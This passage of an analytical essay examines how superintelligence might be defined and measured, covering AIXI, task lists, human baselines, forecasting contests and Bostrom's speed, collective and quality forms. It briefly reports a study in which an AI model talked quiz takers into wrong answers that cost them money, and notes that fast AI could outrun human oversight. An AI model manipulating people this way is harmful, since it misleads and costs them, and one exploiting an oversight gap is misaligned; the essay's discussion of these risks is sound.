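Legg and Hutter justified the weights with Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They wrote that following it is "generally considered the rational and intelligent thing to do". *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their effort to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, maintain that the weighting follows from first principles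 and isn't arbitrary. Wolpert regards a preference for short programs as one more assumption about which problems we will meet.

Wolpert seems to be right about the logic, since no theorem guarantees that the world is simple. Defining superintelligence this way is also difficult because Occam's razor doesn't help us judge which environments matter, even if it is an excellent guide to which ones are probable. Developing a vaccine is a complicated task, and we don't want it to count for less because of that.

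### AIXI and the choice of reference machine

Hutter had already described the agent that gets the highest possible score and named it AIXI. It starts by treating every computable environment as a hypothesis, with simpler ones more probable. After each observation, it raises the probability of the hypotheses that predicted what it observed and lowers that of the others. It then chooses the action with the highest long-run reward, averaged over all the hypotheses and weighted by their probability. It explores when the knowledge gained would increase its expected reward later. As Genewein and colleagues explain, other agents can beat AIXI in particular environments, but none has a higher weighted average score across all of them.

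Nobody can build AIXI, because it is incomputable. To find an environment's exact complexity, a machine would have to determine what every shorter program does, including programs that run forever, and no general method can identify those. Algorithms can approximate AIXI from below, but the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing compute for steady gains in intelligence. Legg and Veness (2011) point out in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that the measure itself is also computable only asymptotically, which makes it hard to turn into a practical test. The formula therefore gives every agent, including every human, an exact score that no one can find out.

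Universal intelligence scores also depend on the reference machine, because a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. Suppose one machine needs a 3-bit program to simulate environment X and a 10-bit program to simulate environment Y, while a second machine needs 10 bits for X and 3 for Y. An agent that is perfect in X and hopeless in Y earns 0.125 from the pair on the first machine and about 0.001 on the second. An agent that is perfect in Y and hopeless in X earns the reverse, so the choice of machine determines which agent ranks as more intelligent.

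The choice of universal machine can greatly change an environment's weight, because *K* is an exponent in the formula. Theorists often treat the choice as harmless because any universal machine can imitate any other by running an interpreter of fixed length, so switching machines changes *K* by no more than a constant. But an interpreter of only 100 bits could change the weight by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30.

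Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that for any computable agent, even one that never does anything, there is a reference machine on which it scores as close as you like to the maximum. They constructed a machine on which the shortest programs simulate environments that give zero reward forever after any departure from the agent's behaviour. If AIXI's builders used the machine constructed for the agent that does nothing, AIXI would also do nothing, because it would expect every other action to lead to zero reward forever. In pure prediction, more data gradually correct a bad starting assumption, but AIXI would never try the other actions and so would never get the data that could correct it.

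No sensible person would choose such a machine, but the formula gives no reason to reject it. Our reason would have to be that it gives weight to the wrong environments, so we must already have a view about which tasks count. Genewein and colleagues concede that the choice of machine may matter in practice and be more than "a theoretical nuisance".

### Tasks of human interest

Genewein and colleagues use the Legg-Hutter measure to support the idea of a continuum of intelligence from AGI through ASI to AIXI, rather than applying it literally. For readers who find "all computable tasks" too broad, they suggest restricting the set to tasks of "current and future human interest". An evaluator could do this by excluding all other tasks or by assigning them lower probability.

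They acknowledge that exclusion would invalidate many of AIXI's optimality guarantees. With the boxes, orders A and C tie over all eight fillings, but C is better once we drop four of them. Likewise, AIXI has the best average over all computable environments, but if we discard most of them, another agent may have the best average over the rest. Genewein and colleagues accept that a large trained model might beat AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks. AIXI is sure to overtake the model only as the set grows broader, and only if AIXI has seen the same training data.

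A tester doesn't need these guarantees, since they concern an agent that nobody can run. Losing them is more serious for the idea of the continuum. The theory shows that AIXI is at the top when we count all computable tasks, but it doesn't show how far performance can exceed human level on the tasks people care about, each of which has almost no weight in the formula. To show that ASI is far above human level on those tasks, Genewein and colleagues have to rely on other evidence they discuss, such as the speed and perfect copying of digital systems.

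"Future human interest" is also hard to define. Someone listing the tasks of human interest in 1900 would not have included designing microchips, and AI will influence what people want done next. An evaluator can at best use a present-day list and revise it.

### Learning speed in place of a list

Goldfeder and colleagues think that lists of skills are hopeless because the possible skills are endless. They want researchers to aim instead for Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, or SAI. A system has SAI if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to tasks outside the human range that "have utility". They measure SAI by how fast the system acquires new skills.

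One advantage of this proposal is that a system would get no special credit for passing Ledger's 1,000 tasks by practising each of them for years. Another is that learning speed affects whether a system could keep up with a job as its duties change.

But a tester still has to choose what the system will learn. If one system masters tax law in an hour and air traffic control in ten, and another does the reverse, neither is simply faster. Wolpert describes a no-free-lunch theorem for learning too. Under certain conditions on how we score mistakes, all learning algorithms generalise equally well on average across every possible pattern.

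Goldfeder and colleagues avoid this result by counting tasks outside the human range only if they are useful. They admit that they haven't defined utility, but mention economic value and societal agreement as candidates and call the choice "largely orthogonal" to their argument. That is hard to accept, because utility determines which of these tasks count, as a task list does in other definitions. The part of their definition about human tasks is also task-based, and it is demanding because *T* is everything people can do and *S* is 100%, though the system may learn each task first.

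They object to most existing definitions of AGI, arguing that human tasks are only a small part of what is possible, so a system that masters them isn't truly general. This may be a fair complaint about the word "general", but it doesn't apply to a definition of superintelligence that specifies its tasks and doesn't claim generality.

They also argue that specialised systems will outperform general ones. They reason that a system with finite energy that tries to learn infinitely many tasks can devote almost no energy to each, so the AI that folds proteins shouldn't also fold laundry. This would follow if every task needed its own share of the energy, but they acknowledge that what a system learns from one task often helps with others. They also accept that a single system could match the specialists if it contained specialised parts. That makes the prediction hard to test, since any successful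 generalist might have such parts.

A task-based definition of superintelligence doesn't require general intelligence to exist. A collection of specialists that together outperformed people at everything would satisfy it as well as a single mind would. LeCun denies that general intelligence exists, yet he has endorsed a goal that includes outperforming people at every task they can do. Denying generality therefore doesn't show that superintelligence in the thin sense is incoherent.

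### When a restriction is fair

Every usable definition restricts or weights the tasks, so a skeptic can't reject one just for that. A skeptic should instead check whether someone chose the tasks to get a particular answer.

Ledger's makers might see the results and then announce that calming an angry client was never a cognitive task. If they exclude all 50 failures this way, Ledger's score rises from 95% to 100% without any change in Ledger. Skeptics can do the reverse by deciding after each success that the task never needed intelligence. Choosing the list of tasks before the test, for reasons unrelated to the system, prevents both. The AI Futures Project's use of American remote jobs meets this standard fairly well, because employers created those jobs for their own purposes.

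By this standard, restricting the tasks to those of human interest is principled, because we want to know how AI will affect people, and patternless problems that nobody will ever face are irrelevant to that. The proposals are much weaker on detail, because "future human interest" and "utility" are both so loose that two honest evaluators could reach opposite verdicts on the same system.

Someone worried about catastrophe may reasonably want a different list, with more weight on AI research or military strategy than on bookkeeping. But the choice of tasks could make the argument circular. If one of the tasks is "take control of a country against all resistance", any system that passes has enormous power by definition, and calling it superintelligent doesn't explain how it got that power. "Plan a military campaign better than the best generals" is a fair task, because a system could pass it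 and still lose the war for lack of troops.

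## Which humans a superhuman system must beat

"Better than the best generals" is still an incomplete standard. It could mean better than one general with a map, a general with a large staff, or a general whose staff use AI. A system can be much better than the first and worse than the last, because people's performance depends heavily on how many of them work together and what equipment they have.

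### Five baselines

Writers on superintelligence use at least five human baselines, often without specifying which one they mean:

- The median person is in the middle of some population. The choice of population matters, because the median radiologist can read an X-ray and the median adult can't.
- The best individual is whoever scores highest when working alone.
- A team of experts can divide the work, and its members can correct one another.
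- A team with ordinary software also has tools such as search engines, spreadsheets and databases.
- A team with AI has AI systems as well, perhaps including the one under test.

Suppose an engineering firm plants 100 faults in the plans for a hospital and gives everyone a week to find them. An AI working alone finds 86. The invented scores below show how it compares with people.

| Who looks for the faults | Faults found | Is the AI superhuman? |
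|---|---|---|
| Median adult | 6 | yes |
| Best inspector in the world | 74 | yes |
| Five expert inspectors, on paper | 82 | yes |
| The same five, with ordinary design software | 91 | no |

The AI's makers could truthfully advertise that it beats the best inspector in the world. But a hospital that replaced its usual team with the AI because of the advertisement would miss 14 faults instead of 9. Suppose the five inspectors find 95 faults when they use both their software and the AI. The AI alone then falls short of the fifth baseline too.

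The right human baseline depends on what we want to know. An employer with one vacancy should compare the AI with the person they would otherwise hire, working with the usual software. Someone asking whether people could resist a hostile system should compare it with large groups using the best tools they have, including other AIs, because that is what the system would face.

### People and their tools

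Narayanan and Kapoor think comparisons with unaided people are misleading. They argue that human ability comes from mastering tools and is not fixed by biology. They point out that a visitor from the prehistoric savanna could not predict an election. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they count AI among these tools, so progress in AI often improves people's performance as well as the machine's.

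This is right about ordinary work. Nobody checks hospital plans on paper when good software is available, so the fourth row of the table is more informative than the third. But if "people" includes people using the AI in question, it is harder to say what that AI would have to do to surpass them.

Suppose that next year's AI finds 97 faults. The inspectors with ordinary software still find 91, but if they can use the AI, they can copy its list and find 97 too. If we ignore the time and cost of asking, any team that can consult a system can at least match it by submitting its answers. The claim that no AI can outperform people who use it is therefore true however powerful the AI is, so it can't be evidence that AI's abilities are limited.

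One remedy is to limit the humans to the tools of a fixed date. Genewein and colleagues noticed that people could otherwise reach superintelligent performance on any task by building a superintelligence and then asking it, so they give their tens of thousands of experts only the technology, textbooks and other cultural products of 2010. They also stipulate that ten years would not be long enough for the group to build a superintelligence. They count the best result the experts could achieve, whether as a group or individually, since some tasks don't benefit from more people.

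Twenty thousand experts working for ten years would put 200,000 years of labour into one problem. Testers could not arrange this, so they would have to estimate the result from what research fields and large companies have achieved, although their members usually work on many problems at once. Because the comparison date is frozen, a system could beat the experts of 2010 and still lose to a company in 2030 whose staff use the AI of 2030.

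Genewein and colleagues also suggested asking whether adding a large group of people leaves the system's results practically unchanged. Copying doesn't defeat this test. Next year's AI would pass if it found 97 faults both alone and with the inspectors. This year's AI fails because the inspectors raise its score from 86 to 95.

Besides finding this bar too high, they thought the name "human obsolescence" would mislead readers, because people would still have to use the system to get results they found worthwhile. Another weakness is that the test doesn't measure how far a system surpasses people. Adding people to a pocket calculator doesn't improve its multiplication, but that doesn't show how much better than people it is.

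### Whether people still add anything

People don't always know when to defer to an AI. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that human-AI combinations did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses came mainly in decision-making tasks, while combinations did better at creating content. Combining the two tended to help when people were better than the AI on their own, and to hurt when the AI was better. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so they involved much weaker systems than today's, but the pattern suggests that adding people will more often make results worse as AI improves.

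In 2005, two American amateurs running several ordinary computers won an online chess tournament open to any mixture of people and machines, finishing ahead of teams that included grandmasters. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, attributed their win to their skill in managing the programs. As chess programs improved, their human partners had less to correct.

Forecasting provides a more recent example in which the human side still helped. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report from Bridgewater AIA Labs, describes a system that searches the news, makes several forecasts of the same event and reconciles them. It did worse than the consensus price on active prediction markets, where traders bet on future events. But combining the system's forecasts with the market's gave better results than the market alone, and therefore better results than the system alone. Each must have had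 information that the other lacked or had used badly. (A market price isn't a purely human forecast, though, because traders can use AI too.)

### A prediction about forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams with "simple automated tools." They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. These predictions don't depend on whether people can copy the AI.

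Their reason is what they call irreducible error. Chance plays such a large part in events like elections that even an ideal forecaster would often be wrong, and they think good human forecasters are already close to that limit. They contrast forecasting with chess, where massive computation gives a machine a decisive advantage. They think forecasting involves fairly simple computation, so a trained team with simple tools can extract almost all the useful information from the evidence.

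Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author of *AI 2027*, replied for his co-authors in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He agreed that there is a limit to forecasting skill but saw no reason to put it at the human level, or even to think that there is a single human level. The best forecaster in a village will usually lose to the best in a city, who will lose to the best in the world. He argued that anyone looking for the limit in 1980 would have picked professional pundits. In 2010 they would have picked individual "superforecasters", the small group of exceptionally accurate forecasters identified by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, and in 2020 teams of superforecasters. He added that evolution on the savanna put no particular pressure on our ancestors to do well in forecasting contests.

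Narayanan and Kapoor answered that Alexander had assumed the biological view of human ability, which they reject. They wrote that the limit can move because better polling makes better forecasts possible and training helps people use the extra data. Some of that training might come from research done with AI.

This deals with the savanna but not with Alexander's history. If every earlier guess about the limit was too low, we need a good reason to trust the latest one, and the only reason they give is the comparison with chess. A movable limit also makes their prediction harder to test. If an AI pulled ahead by finding better data, they could reply that trained people with the same data would do just as well. That might be true, but someone would have to test it by giving people the data.

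### Results against professional forecasters

*Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a sound comparison requires. Evaluators should define which population the human participants represent and recruit enough participants. People and machines should face the same questions and scoring rules. Evaluators should also account for differences in effort and tools, and report how uncertain the result is.

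The forecasting website Metaculus comes close to this standard. Its *FutureEval Spring Results* describes a contest in early 2026 between ten professional forecasters, or Pros, and the ten best of 173 AI bots. Metaculus picked the Pros for their records on the site and the bots for their results on separate questions, so that luck on the shared questions couldn't get a bot onto the team. Both teams forecast the same 99 questions. The Pros had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered during the last hour and a half and couldn't see the Pros' forecasts. The human baseline is therefore a team of experts with at least ordinary software, and also with AI if the Pros consulted chatbots.

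For a question with a yes-or-no answer, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts. The bots' score was

100 × ln(*b* / *p*),

where *b* and *p* are the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to what actually happened. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better. The right-hand column below translates each season's average into a single forecast in which the Pros gave the correct outcome a 60% chance. The last row comes from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

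| Season | Bot team's average score | Bots' forecast if the Pros' was 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 53.6% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 54.9% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 50.3% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 49.1% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 59.8% |

The bots had almost caught up with the Pros by 2026. The Pros' lead in the summer was so small that two equally good teams would show a gap at least as large by chance about 94% of the time. As individuals, four of the ten Pros still beat every bot, but Pros took only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

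The scoring method also matters. In the spring, the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins, so the average scores were nearly equal. A definition that counts the tasks a system wins would have put the Pros clearly ahead.

The same contests also show how extra members can harm a team. In the summer, a team of the ten best bots scored −0.26 against the Pros, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08, because the weaker bots pulled its forecasts away from those of the better bots. People who join a much stronger AI could worsen its performance in the same way.

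None of this refutes Narayanan and Kapoor, because a bot team that ties with the Pros has not outperformed them. But it isn't strong evidence for a limit at the human level either, since bots that were about to overtake people would draw level with them first. The change from spring to summer was too small to distinguish from chance, so it doesn't show whether the bots are still gaining or have stopped.

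Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people, has changed his mind. His *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) shows the August 20 interim standings of another Metaculus contest, with bots in first, fourth and fifth place. He has been working with Preseen, an AI forecasting company. A single contest also involves a lot of luck.

### Old forecasts and copied prices

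Some claims that AI has beaten superforecasters rest on much weaker comparisons. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus' research and other studies, notes that several papers tested models on questions whose answers were already known. Those answers may have been in a model's training data or turned up in a search.

ForecastBench avoids that problem by using questions about events that haven't happened yet, but its human forecasts are old. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. It had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024. According to its earlier post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the original superforecasters and the latest models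 had no questions in common, so the institute compares them by adjusting their scores for the difficulty of the questions.

That is a reasonable way to use old data, but it doesn't follow Wei and colleagues' recommendation to give people and machines the same questions. If the adjustment slightly overstates how hard the newer questions are, it will also slightly overstate how well the models did. The institute warned that the comparison becomes less reliable with time, and said the results fit parity better than AI superiority. It planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

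Some of the questions also come from prediction markets, and the benchmark gives forecasters the market price. A model could therefore score well by copying the market. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Good Judgment is a superforecasting company with an interest in the outcome, but the objection is sound. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analyst, Dominus (2026), found that 442 of the forecasters with enough completed questions had done worse than the price they were given. None, including the superforecasters' median, had clearly beaten it once Dominus allowed for the number of forecasters tested. A model that matches superforecasters on these questions may therefore have done little more than match the market.

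AI looks much stronger if the definition limits cost and time. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander described asking an AI service for the chance that a project to prevent respiratory infections would halve the rate of colds by 2040. The service answered 7% after five minutes and charged $8. A human superforecaster put the chance at 5–10%. Alexander estimated that hiring a team of superforecasters for a question like this would cost tens of thousands of dollars and take weeks. No team of experts could do much with $8 and five minutes, so a system that only ties with the Pros could be far ahead of people given the same money and time.

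A company founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Alexander suggests that AI can search hundreds of markets a week for mispriced bets that skilled people would also notice if they had the time. If so, the profits would show that the AI is faster than people, but not that it forecasts any single event better than the best of them.

### How much better a forecaster could be

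Narayanan and Kapoor don't specify in their prediction how large a lead would count as "meaningfully" outperforming people. This matters if even a perfect forecaster could be only slightly better than the Pros.

Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study of prediction markets, suspects that forecasting doesn't have much room for improvement. On sports results and film takings, the markets' errors were only 3–6% smaller than those of simple statistical models. In a second 2026 post, *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (Astral Codex Ten), Alexander replies that sports are unusually hard to predict because leagues try to keep teams evenly matched. He compares Brier scores, which measure the squared gap between a forecast and what happened. The markets beat a constant guess of 50% by 0.04 in the sports study, while the Pros on Metaculus beat it by 0.13, so world events must be more predictable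 than the sports results were.

Alexander then makes three rough estimates of the limit, on a scale where GPT-4 scores 0, the best AI forecasters about 30, the Pros about 35 and a perfect forecaster about 100:

- If AI ends up ahead of the best people by as much as the markets were ahead of the simple models, it reaches 56.
- If its lead matches that of Samotsvety, an exceptionally successful forecasting team, over ordinary superforecasters, it reaches 65.
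- If the best human forecasters are as far from perfect as the best chess players, it reaches 85.

To show what these scores mean, he imagines an event that will happen but that a market full of excellent forecasters puts at 50%. The three AIs would give it chances of 54%, 56% and 62% on average. Metaculus' formula turns these seemingly disappointing numbers into leads of about 8, 11 and 22 points. The Pros led the bots by 11 points in the third quarter of 2024 and by 20 in the second quarter of 2025, when nobody would have denied that people were meaningfully better.

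Alexander admits that much of this is rough calculation done with help from AI, and each estimate assumes that AI's lead will resemble some earlier lead. He puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best people at about 70%, although he has found no decisive refutation of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. He expects the results of the next two years to settle the question.

### Persuasion

Alexander makes the same objection to the prediction about persuasion. Someone who had never left their village, he writes, could not have foreseen a person as charismatic as Ronald Reagan, so we shouldn't assume that the most persuasive people we know of are at the limit of persuasiveness.

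Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, tested something close to the prediction. People took an online quiz for money while a persuader argued for a particular answer in a live chat. The persuader was either another participant, who earned a bonus for succeeding, or the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model succeeded more often than the human persuaders did, including when it argued for wrong answers, which reduced the quiz takers' earnings.

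An older AI model could already talk quiz takers into answers that lost them money, and it did so better than paid amateurs. But the prediction was about trained people, and these persuaders were not professional salespeople or fraudsters. The quiz takers also had little to lose, and they were misled about facts rather than persuaded to knowingly act against their interests. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out in 2025 that the AI manipulation of elections many people had expected had not happened. This is weak evidence about AI's ability, because it also depends on what campaigns tried to do with AI. In a direct test, trained persuaders and AI would compete to talk people out of money they could not afford to lose, but no ethics committee would approve that.

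## Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

An AI that finds more faults in a set of hospital plans than any team of inspectors might read faster than they do. It might divide the plans among thousands of copies of itself, or notice kinds of fault that never occur to an inspector. Bostrom's 2014 book treats these as three forms of superintelligence. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018), a paper on keeping AI's abilities near the human level, quotes his definitions:

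- A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster".
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together do far better, over a wide range of general fields, than "any current cognitive system".
- A quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter".

Bostrom used "much faster" to mean at least a hundred times faster. He wrote that a mind running at 10,000 times human speed could finish a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.

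A tester could detect speed superintelligence by timing the system, provided that the tasks covered everything people can do and the work was as good as theirs. Language models can already take in several books in seconds, but that alone doesn't show that they can do everything a human reader can. To detect collective superintelligence, the tester would compare the system with the best existing organisations, then remove some of its members to check that its results depend on the number of members.

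Quality is harder to test for. A tester could run a single copy of the system at human speed and see whether it still solved problems that no person or group could. The 2018 paper allows for an AI that is qualitatively superintelligent even though its hardware limits it to human speed. But a tester cannot show that no person or group could ever solve a problem, only that none has so far.

### Thinking time and waiting time

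The AI researcher Yorick Wilks (2019) doubts that speed itself makes a program more intelligent. He thinks that a program with a very large memory needs a reliable way to search it, and that anyone can get more raw speed by adding processors. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) distinguishes a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion. If a whole simulated society sped up uniformly, its members might notice no change in one another and see only the outside world slowing down.

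Whether speed counts under a task-based definition depends on the tasks' time limits. A mind that did a person's week of work in an hour might only produce things a person could also produce, but it would outperform people on any week-long task with a one-day deadline.

It would gain much less on work that involves waiting. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a computation helps only as far as the other parts allow. The same arithmetic applies to projects. If thinking takes up a fraction *p* of a project's time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole project becomes

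1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*)

times faster. Suppose that developing a vaccine takes 90 weeks of thinking and 10 weeks of waiting for cells to grow, and that the two can't overlap.

| Thinking speed | Weeks of thinking | Weeks of waiting | Gain for the whole project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 90 | 10 | none |
| 10 times human | 9 | 10 | 5.3 times |
| 100 times human | 0.9 | 10 | 9.2 times |
| 10,000 times human | 0.009 | 10 | 9.99 times |
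| Infinite | 0 | 10 | 10 times |

On this project, thinking ten times faster saves 81 weeks, and any further speedup can save at most nine more. Genewein and colleagues want an ASI to finish in perhaps a tenth of the time experts need, which even an infinitely fast thinker would only just manage here.

A fast thinker might, however, change the plan to reduce the waiting. Suppose the ten weeks consist of ten one-week experiments, each with a yes-or-no result that determines what to try next. The fast thinker could work out every possible sequence in advance and run all the experiments at once. The wait would fall to one week and the greatest possible gain would rise to 100 times, but the laboratory would have to run 1,023 experiments instead of ten. Genewein and colleagues suggest saving time by starting with better hypotheses, so that fewer experiments are needed. Finding those hypotheses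 takes better as well as faster thinking.

Proving a theorem or translating a program into another programming language consists mostly of thinking. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI project that moved a codebase of about 500,000 lines to a new language in under two weeks. Other work depends on processes that nobody can speed up. In *Superintelligence 5*, the discussion of this chapter in Grace's 2014 reading group, one participant pointed out that drug developers must follow patients for years and that some astronomical events happen only once a decade. Another observed that a farmer who thought ten times faster would still get one summer a year. Work that depends on courts, voters or customers also has to wait for them to decide.

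The technology writer Kevin Kelly, whose view came up a week later in *Superintelligence 6*, also expects faster thought to have to wait for slower processes. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* uses this point against Bostrom's suggestion that AI might go from below human level to far above it within days. It says that science and engineering don't move that quickly, though it allows that running a simulated human mind at high speed might change this to some degree. Much AI research takes place inside computers, but it has bottlenecks too.

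Speed can matter for control even where it adds little to output. Sandberg (2018) notes that large machines respond slowly and that communication has already reached a fundamental speed limit, so faster computing may not make our dealings with the physical world much faster. But he also warns of a growing gap between the speed of computation and the speed of human oversight. If a supervisor takes one minute to react, a mind running at 1,000 times human speed has the equivalent of more than 16 hours to think.

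### Firms, sciences and copies

A company also consists of many smaller intellects, and it can do things that no individual can. But Bostrom (1998) argued in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* that companies are not superintelligences, because they are not intellects and they do much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

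The first reason doesn't apply to his 2014 definition of the collective form, which requires only a system made up of intellects. One participant in the reading group thought that Wal-Mart and South Korea were already more general and more powerful problem-solvers than any living person. But the definition still excludes them, because a collective superintelligence must vastly outstrip every current cognitive system, and Wal-Mart doesn't vastly outstrip its rivals.

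Bostrom used "current" to mean the early twenty-first century. He thought that a world population 50% larger would fall well short of collective superintelligence, while an Earth with a million times as many people would qualify. He also allowed that humanity today might be close to superintelligent by the standards of the Ice Age.

Grace found this moving threshold strange. She argued that if something special will happen when an AI reaches a certain level of intelligence, we should at first sight expect the same when an organisation reaches it. The participant who had mentioned Wal-Mart replied that Bostrom was mainly interested in something outside humanity that could become invincible, which Wal-Mart is unlikely to do. This explains why Bostrom wrote little about firms in the book, but it would be a bad reason to exclude them from the definition. If a firm doesn't count as superintelligent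 because it isn't invincible, then calling an AI superintelligent assumes that the AI is invincible.

If a system only had to outperform any individual across many domains to count as superintelligent, large firms would arguably have qualified for a century or more, and people have lived with them under company law, taxes and competition. The word "superintelligence" would then lose most of its force. Genewein and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring ASI to outperform large groups of experts. Bostrom sometimes set the bar higher still. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) points out that he also compared machines with "the combined intellectual capability of all of humanity".

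A scientific field falls further short than a firm does. Biochemists together know more about proteins than any one person does, but their field can't do unrelated tasks such as running a restaurant. A field's output also grows more slowly than its size. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s.

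One participant in the reading group had calculated that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He blamed poor organisation, since scientists can't read most of what their colleagues write. A physicist who worked on graphene thought instead that the easy experiments had already been done. The physicist's first experiment had been simple, and each one after it was harder. A group of AIs that communicated better could do far more than today's scientists if poor organisation is the cause, but they would face the same harder problems if the easy discoveries have gone.

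A million copies of one AI, each as capable as a good engineer, wouldn't be a collective superintelligence just because of their number. Wal-Mart has about two million employees and isn't one. Any large advantage would have to come from how the copies work together.

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds that increase with computing power. AI can take in and produce information faster, process it faster, and hold more of it in memory. It can also move from one computer to another, make perfect copies of itself, and share what it learns at high bandwidth. The last two make the clearest difference to an organisation.

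A firm that wants another human expert has to find one or spend years training one, but a copied AI has the original's skills and memories from the start. Bostrom (2009) wrote in *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as his later book, that copies would start life fully fledged. Their owner could also pause them when there was no work and restart them later without loss.

When an employee learns something, colleagues have to hear or read about it to learn it too. AI systems can pass on full records of an experience, and identical systems can pool the changes that training makes to their networks. Genewein and colleagues caution that an agent can't always learn how to make decisions from a record of what another agent did alone.

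High bandwidth could also reduce the layers of management a firm needs. A human chief executive would need about eight working years to spend ten minutes with each of 100,000 employees, so large firms have layers of managers who summarise what the people below them know. An AI chief executive might in effect talk to everyone. It could also respond faster than firms do now. Grace pointed out that when someone steals chewing gum from a shop, an employee reacts at once, but the company worked out its response months or years earlier, when it set up the procedures.

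Copies may share their mistakes too. If five people each answer a question correctly 80% of the time and err independently, a majority vote will be right about 94% of the time. Five copies that always make the same mistakes will be right only 80% of the time, and adding more copies won't help. Real copies can differ if they get different instructions or work on different material. Genewein and colleagues call it an open question how far such a group could match the gains that people get from specialisation and diversity.

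Grace suggested that one fast mind could do almost anything that a comparable group could, because it can do the parts of a job in turn and doesn't need to consult anyone. A thousand minds and one mind running a thousand times as fast supply the same number of hours of thought, but the single mind has the advantage when each step depends on the last. Both produce a very large amount of human-level work.

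### A better kind of mind

Bostrom wrote that a quality superintelligence would be at least as superior to people as people are to elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees. He argued that neither speed nor numbers fully explains why people are more intelligent than other animals. Elephants and whales probably have brains with more raw computing power than ours, and ants live in large, well-ordered societies. He credited particular features of the human brain, such as those that make complex language possible. He thought that another feature of similar importance would make us superintelligent.

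The reading group discussed a proposal for a part of the mind specialised for computer code, an idea one participant credited to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. People see at a glance that a chair is blocking a doorway because much of the brain is devoted to vision. A mind with similar equipment for code might see a programming error just as easily.

The animal comparison is weaker than it looks. *Superintelligence 8* quotes a review of Bostrom's book by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who points out that brains grew much more before humans appeared, without a comparable gain in power. He suggests that a supercomputer may be to us as an elephant is to a mouse, with a far bigger brain but no power to rule.

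Bostrom pointed to the abilities of small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers to show that human intelligence doesn't depend entirely on large societies. Grace replied that such bands still inherit knowledge from many earlier generations through language. The human advantage might therefore lie largely in accumulating knowledge together, which is closer to collective superintelligence.

The physicist David Deutsch gives a reason to think there is no further step of this kind. In his view, people are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that can be explained. He compares this with the universality of computers, which lets even an old laptop run any program, given enough time and memory. Chimpanzees never became universal explainers, so the gap between them and us doesn't imply a similar gap above us. Any advantage a machine had would be in speed and memory, and people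 can add to both with tools.

If Deutsch is right, quality superintelligence as Bostrom imagined it is impossible. But something that people can understand in principle may take longer than a lifetime to understand. Someone who spent five seconds on each step of a proof with a billion easy steps would need about 700 years of full-time work to read it. Understanding a solution is also easier than finding one. A participant in the reading group imagined giving a monkey an immensely powerful computer. The monkey would know that it wanted bananas but not what program to write. People do far better than the monkey, but they also often fail to find methods that seem obvious once explained.

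Some critics object more broadly that talk of superintelligence describes better equipment, not a better kind of mind. They say its advocates promise a mind beyond our comprehension but offer evidence about faster chips, larger memories and easier copying. In the same way, a telescope lets an astronomer see farther without giving her a new kind of sight. These critics still expect AI to malfunction at enormous speed and scale, but in familiar ways that engineers can study and prevent, and they worry that talk of incomprehensible minds encourages fatalism.

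The objection is fair against anyone who infers an incomprehensible mind from a list of hardware specifications. It is much weaker against a task-based definition, which doesn't depend on how a system works internally. If an AI designs a drug that cures patients, it has succeeded at the task whether we attribute the success to its mind or its hardware.

The line between speed and quality is also hard to draw. Suppose a program has to find duplicates in a list of a million names. Comparing every name with every other takes about 500 billion comparisons. Sorting the list first cuts this to roughly 20 million, making the program about 25,000 times faster on the same computer. A participant in the reading group noted that such an improvement looks like a gain in speed, but that someone who used it to search for designs or theorems might seem to have become cleverer.

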